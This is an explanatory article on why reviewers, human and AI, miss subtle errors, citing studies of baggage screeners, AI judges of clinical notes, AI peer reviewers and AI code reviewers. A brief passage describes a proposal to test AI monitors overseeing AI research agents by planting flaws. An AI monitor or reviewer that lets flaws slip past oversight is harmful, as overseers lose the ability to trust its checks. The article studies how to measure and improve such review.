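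Among errors of the same kind, larger ones are easier to notice and tend to do more harm. *For the record* mentions a speech-recognition system that wrote "ten minutes" when the spoken instruction was to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day. An orthodontist who read the note would notice the error immediately. "Fifteen hours" would be much easier to miss, but would also do less harm. When larger errors are the more harmful ones, reviewers remove a larger share of the harm than of the errors. A calculation that uses one average severity and one average catch rate for all wrong durations would therefore underestimate how much harm review removes.

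Many subtle errors are also trivial. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* classified 38 errors that journals had corrected after publication. Six were major, meaning they affected the study's conclusions, 20 were minor and 12 were trivial. One of the major errors gave the length of a study as 158 weeks instead of 216, a mistake nobody could detect from the number alone. Journals have little reason to correct trivial errors, so these probably make up a larger share of all the errors that pass review than of this sample. But the sample leaves out any major errors that nobody has found.

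When reviewers compare a document with its source, most of the errors they find can be substantial. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* describes the review of records that staff extract from papers for a database of immunology research. Reviewers raised 192 issues with the records for 97 papers. Only ten were typing errors, and nearly half were major, such as missing experiments or wrong results. These are errors that reviewers caught, whereas the study on errata covers errors they missed, so a proper test would need both counts for the same documents.

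Reviewers may also look hardest where the stakes are high. The physicians' results with dictated notes fit this, though the researchers didn't track where the physicians looked. But extra attention helps less with subtle errors. Suppose a reviewer examines 40% of most drafts but 80% of the passages about drug doses, and recognises 95% of the gross errors and 30% of the subtle ones in whatever they examine. In the passages about doses, the catch rate doubles for both kinds, from 38% to 76% for gross errors and from 12% to 24% for subtle ones.

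Gross errors can do the most damage when an automated system acts on them before anyone reads them. Suppose the water department's computer uses the figure for cartridge life to remind people to replace their filters, and each household filters five litres a day. With the correct figure of 379 litres, the reminder arrives after 76 days. The bad conversion to 455 litres delays it to 91 days, while an absurd 379,000 litres delays it by more than 200 years, unless a programmer has set an upper limit. There are no good data on how often this happens with AI output.

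Subtle errors tend to last longer once people start using a document. The harm formula assumes that an error missed in review does its full harm, but a later reader may still find it. Suppose each reader has the same chance p of noticing the error, and the first one who does gets it corrected. The average number of people who rely on it before then is:

(1 − p) ÷ p

If 80% of readers would notice a gross error, it misleads an average of 0.25 readers before one notices it. If only 2% would notice a subtle error, the average is 49. The subtle error misleads almost 200 times as many people, so it does far more total harm even if it harms each of them no more than the gross error would.

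Published errors can take months to correct. Margalida and Colomer (2016), in *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*, put the time to correction at 136 days for *Science*, 232 for *PNAS* and 233 for *Nature*. Meanwhile, other researchers can cite an error or build on it, and a correction to the original paper doesn't fix the later ones. Gross errors can also spread this way if nobody examines them, as the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" did.

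A similar argument applies in court, where a judge might accept a false description of a real case and repeat it in a ruling that later courts cite. Such a description would then be worse than an invented case, although nobody has counted how often this happens.

Persistence matters less when a single use does all the damage, as it can when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline.

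## What helps reviewers find subtle errors?

Some remedies get reviewers to examine more of a draft, some make its errors easier to recognise, and others leave the checking to an AI reviewer, a test or a proof. To catch the misattributed figure in the water report, the editor might learn to check figures like the 97%, follow a link to where the number supposedly appears in the trial, or have a program search the trial for it.

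### Planting errors to keep people looking

Airport X-ray screeners almost never see a real bomb, which makes them more likely to miss one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. A screener who spots the weapon learns at once that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) says that many countries require the system, but that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

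*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets improve the search itself. Thirty-two students looked for a T or an O among 24 similar shapes, and each letter appeared in only one display in ten. In one version of the task, the researchers added 50 test displays to the 150 ordinary ones. Each test display contained a letter and was followed by feedback. Students found 75.6% of the letters in the ordinary displays in this version and 68.0% without the tests, so they missed about a quarter fewer. False alarms did not reliably change. The students spent no longer on each ordinary display without a letter, but they had a third more displays to search.

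Eye tracking suggested that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the tests had used most, and that they didn't inspect more shapes before giving up. In another experiment, 160 students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the tests. So an editor who practices spotting impossible dates would probably not get better at spotting misattributed figures. To help with subtle errors, the water department would have to plant subtle ones, and then make sure that none stayed in the leaflet. Whether the method works at all for paragraphs of text is still a guess.

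*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI companies, where AI monitors check most of what AI agents do in research and pass possible problems to human reviewers. A company would plant flaws and count how many got past both the monitors and the reviewers. According to the paper, nobody has yet run such a test of those reviewers, or at least published one.

Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed. An eye tracker that showed people which areas they had not yet looked at did not make them more thorough, and a forced delay before answering did not solve the problem. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. Studies in which two people searched the same display had conflicting results.

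In the one of these experiments that came closest to testing smaller batches, showing people half of each display at a time didn't help them find rare targets. Giving an editor five pages instead of fifty could still help, because attention has much longer to drift over fifty pages than over one display.

### Making errors easier to recognise

Software can mark the text that seems most likely to be wrong. Shafto's readers corrected many more errors when bold italics marked them, but those marks were always right. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested more realistic marks on 24 professional translators, who corrected machine translations into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain text, while the others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, on the translation model's own uncertainty, or on what earlier translators had changed.

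None of these highlights made the translators consistently faster. Two thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The highlights based on earlier translators' changes were meant as a best case, yet they differed only modestly from the automatic ones. Only three translators per language saw each kind of highlight, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

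Highlights can also make people less careful with the rest of the text. Suppose a reviewer recognises 30% of the subtle errors in a plain draft. With highlights, they recognise 70% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones. If the software marks 60% of the errors, the overall rate is:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%

If the highlights cover only 20% of the errors, the detection rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 30%. The reviewer catches no more errors than without highlights and also has to check the false highlights.

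A link to the exact source passage makes a claim quicker to check. Without it, the editor would have to read a whole trial report to establish that the 97% isn't there. But the link only helps if people use it, and a test of AI reviewers suggests that access alone may not be enough. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and gave Claude Code, a coding agent, access to the archive that holds many of the cited papers. Claude Code never retrieved any of them, and it caught 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a reviewing system the researchers built to read the cited papers every time, caught 46.7%.

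Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so the reading may not explain the whole difference. Skepthical had no advantage on citations in machine-learning papers, which the models seemed to know better. Still, a form that requires the editor to paste the supporting sentence would probably achieve more than a link the editor can ignore.

Reviewers can also work out their own answer before they see the AI's. The emergency physicians in Seoul had done so, and five of the six removed the invented splint. The study had no comparison group that edited without this preparation, so it doesn't show how much the preparation helped. Writing every note twice would also cancel the time the AI saves.

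Listing only what the document must contain takes much less work. An editor who looks up the manufacturer's instructions and writes down the necessary warnings before opening the draft can then check the draft against that list, and may notice that the hot-water warning is missing. The best evidence for this method comes from AI systems that check clinical notes.

### How AI judges can find omissions

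An AI judge is a model that reads a source and a draft and reports problems. Fox and colleagues built their pairs of clinical notes to test whether such judges notice missing facts. They proceeded as follows:

1. A model listed the facts in the transcript of a consultation, and three other models checked the list.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note, which became the clean version.
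3. Two models graded how much the loss of each fact would matter, and the lower grade counted.
4. The researchers made a flawed copy of the clean note by removing, adding or altering one fact.
5. A judge read the transcript with each version of the note and gave a verdict or a score.

They then calculated how well each judge told the two versions apart:

discrimination = share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

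The researchers tried eight designs, which varied what they asked the judge to check, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Even the best design gave the incomplete note a lower score in only 43% of pairs, and it gave both notes the same score in 41%.

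In practice, a judge has no clean copy to compare a note against. On single notes, the best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge's sensitivity was close to zero, like that of a human reviewer who doesn't expect a warning.

The approach that worked had a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grade how much each one mattered, and then check whether the note included it. The system flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 39.7% of those with a critical one, and it wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. If 154 of 1,000 notes had an omission, as in the census of commercial scribes, the system would at these rates correctly flag about 38 notes, wrongly flag 23, and miss 116 incomplete ones.

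Checking each fact separately helped more than providing the list. When an ordinary judge received the list but gave one overall score, its discrimination rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. A version that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79. An overall score obscures a single omission because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the share present by less than three percentage points.

Putting the same procedure into a single long prompt caught more, 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. It cost under five cents a note, about a tenth as much as the separate steps, but it gave only a low score, while the separate steps named the missing fact. A clinician can check for a missing allergy much faster than reread the whole note. Neither method did well when another part of the note repeated the missing fact, and the thresholds had to be reset for notes from real products.

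### How AI reviewers do on research papers

Zubeldia and colleagues provide the best measurement of how an error's visibility affects AI reviewers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and made each error subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error changed the second decimal place of a number in the abstract, while a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. They then tested twelve AI reviewers, one of them only on the astrophysics papers.

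The AI reviewers generally caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, as people do. The three strongest reviewers caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. Overall, Skepthical caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61.3% and 81.1%. AI judges decided what counted as a catch, and a person checked their decisions for only one paper.

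False alarms were fairly rare. Skepthical raised about seven objections per original paper, and 3% to 4% of them were clearly false. For most other reviewers, fewer than 10% were. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The instructions made a large difference. Claude Code caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence to write a referee's report, and 61.0% with detailed instructions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older models on 145 planted errors, and telling them to verify a paper's claims raised the catch rate from 12.1% to 22.2%.

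These rates look much better than the roughly 30% of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers reported, but the papers and the errors were different. The AI reviewers also looked more for contradictions and wrong numbers than for weaknesses in trial design.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, including more errors of judgement and omission. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting important text. The best system then caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The best system made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments that weren't about planted errors were right. A person would have to read all 512 to learn about the 71 errors.

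### Naming the defect and passing the patch

An AI reviewer can also find an error and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 AI-written patches, or code changes, for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers counted 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed stricter tests, and 35 as correct. The models could run the code and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

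| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

More effort helped every model, though Sonnet's improvement narrowly failed the researchers' main statistical test. Nearly all of Opus's gain came between low and medium effort. If about 83% of patches were correct before review, about 91% of those Opus accepted at high effort would be correct.

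Across all the settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, but in 111 of those reviews they named the defect in their comments. At high effort, Haiku rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches but named the defect in about 33, so someone who read only its verdicts would have missed some useful warnings. The researchers did not report how often comments on correct patches raised similar concerns, so the false alarm rate from following up every comment is unknown.

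Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Of the other 23, Opus at high effort accepted 8, or 35%. An AI coder classified the patches after the results were in, so even this lower figure is uncertain. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews code in this way.

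Familiarity with the right answer did not seem to help. In reviews where Opus apparently drew on its memory of the official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have accepted patches that looked enough like the fix it remembered, much as people accept Moses in place of Noah in a question about the ark. But the patches in those reviews may have been harder to judge.

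### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer is much less useful if it misses the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of subtle errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0, both miss 16% of the errors. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 28%, and with a correlation of 1 they both miss 40%, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

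Litvak's results fall between these extremes. Running the same model three times found no extra errors, but pooling all eleven systems raised the total from 71 to 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been less than 1 in 6,000. But they all missed seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. One paper, for example, no longer included its statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged this.

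Human reviewers seem to overlap less in their criticisms than AI reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Any two AI reviewers shared about 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Of the issues the AI reviewers raised, 26% appeared in no human review. An AI reviewer can therefore add a lot to a human review, while a second AI reviewer probably adds less.

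The problem may be worse when a model reviews its own work. It may miss a real error because it still holds the false belief that caused it. Planted errors can be ones the model would never have made, so tests that use them probably overstate how well it catches its own.

Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. In the first, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an incorrect leap-year rule, in each of five attempts.

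The second experiment used bugs that broke business rules. At first the functions' descriptions stated the rules, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with them. After Zietsman removed those statements, Claude still caught three of the five bugs every time, partly because the code contained clues. It caught a fourth in four out of five attempts. It never caught the fifth, which used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. The code was tidy and the method would have been fine elsewhere, but bond traders conventionally use a different one.

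In the third experiment, four AI tools reviewed five more functions, and catch rates for individual bugs again ranged from every attempt to none. One function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Claude marked the swapped values as correct in all five attempts, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. None of the four tools caught a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Five bugs per experiment are too few for the percentages to mean much, but the fuel example shows how a model's error about a rule could lead it both to write a bug and to approve it. Using a model from another company helps only if that model gets the rule right.

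### Tests, proofs and code that nobody reads

Zietsman proposes writing the rule down as a test, which states the right answer for a particular case and fails if the code gives a different one. Such tests caught all 15 bugs, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were, so the result doesn't show how many errors ordinary tests would catch. Still, once someone has put the rule into a test, the person running it doesn't need to know about aviation or bond trading.

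A test can also state a general rule. For the earlier function that returns the last n readings, one such rule is:

for every list and every n ≥ 0, number of readings returned = the smaller of n and the length of the list

A program that tries many values of n will soon reach zero and expose the bug. A machine-checked proof would have to cover every list and every n, so nobody could complete one for this function, which breaks the rule when n is zero.

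But the rule also omits which n readings to return, so a function that returned the first n instead of the last would satisfy it. A proof assistant would certify that function, as it would the "disproof" of Fermat's last theorem. Proof removes the need to check the steps, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what they meant.

Programs can check parts of ordinary documents too. They can recalculate the cartridge's capacity in litres, reject 31 June as a date and search the cited trial for the 97% figure. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, the same Claude model caught 79.1% of numerical errors in astrophysics papers by reading alone and 91.1% when it could also run code and use other tools. The tools brought no reliable gain on machine learning papers, which had fewer calculations to check.

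Some programmers now rely on tests so heavily that they don't read the code. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes a July 2026 post by Robert C. Martin, the author of a well-known book on writing readable code. Martin's strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents" and to surround the agents with tests and other checks instead. He thought reading the code would give up the agents' speed. According to Seemann, Martin has since backed away from some of this.

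Seemann first asked how anyone could know that the code was correct if no human read it. Seemann now accepts that reading never guaranteed correctness either, and argues that a process without human readers only has to produce fewer defects than one with them. Seemann doesn't claim that any process has achieved this yet.

Tests seem better than reviewers for checking any rule that someone can write down, because tests run again after every change, while a reviewer has to notice the same problem each time. Zietsman gives the example of an agent that tidies working code and deletes a safety check because it looks like clutter. A reviewer may well approve the neater version, but a test of that check would fail.

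The case for relying on tests is much weaker when nobody has written the rules down. The water department leaves out readings from days with pipe repairs, but no test will reveal this until someone remembers to include the rule. Seemann considers missing tests the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write the tests first. So it makes sense for people who know the department's rules to spend their time looking for gaps in the tests. Because a wrong test can sound right, they should also work through actual examples, such as a request for zero readings.

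Seemann expects courts to hold the person who approved a release responsible for any remaining bugs, even if an AI system wrote them and nobody read the code.
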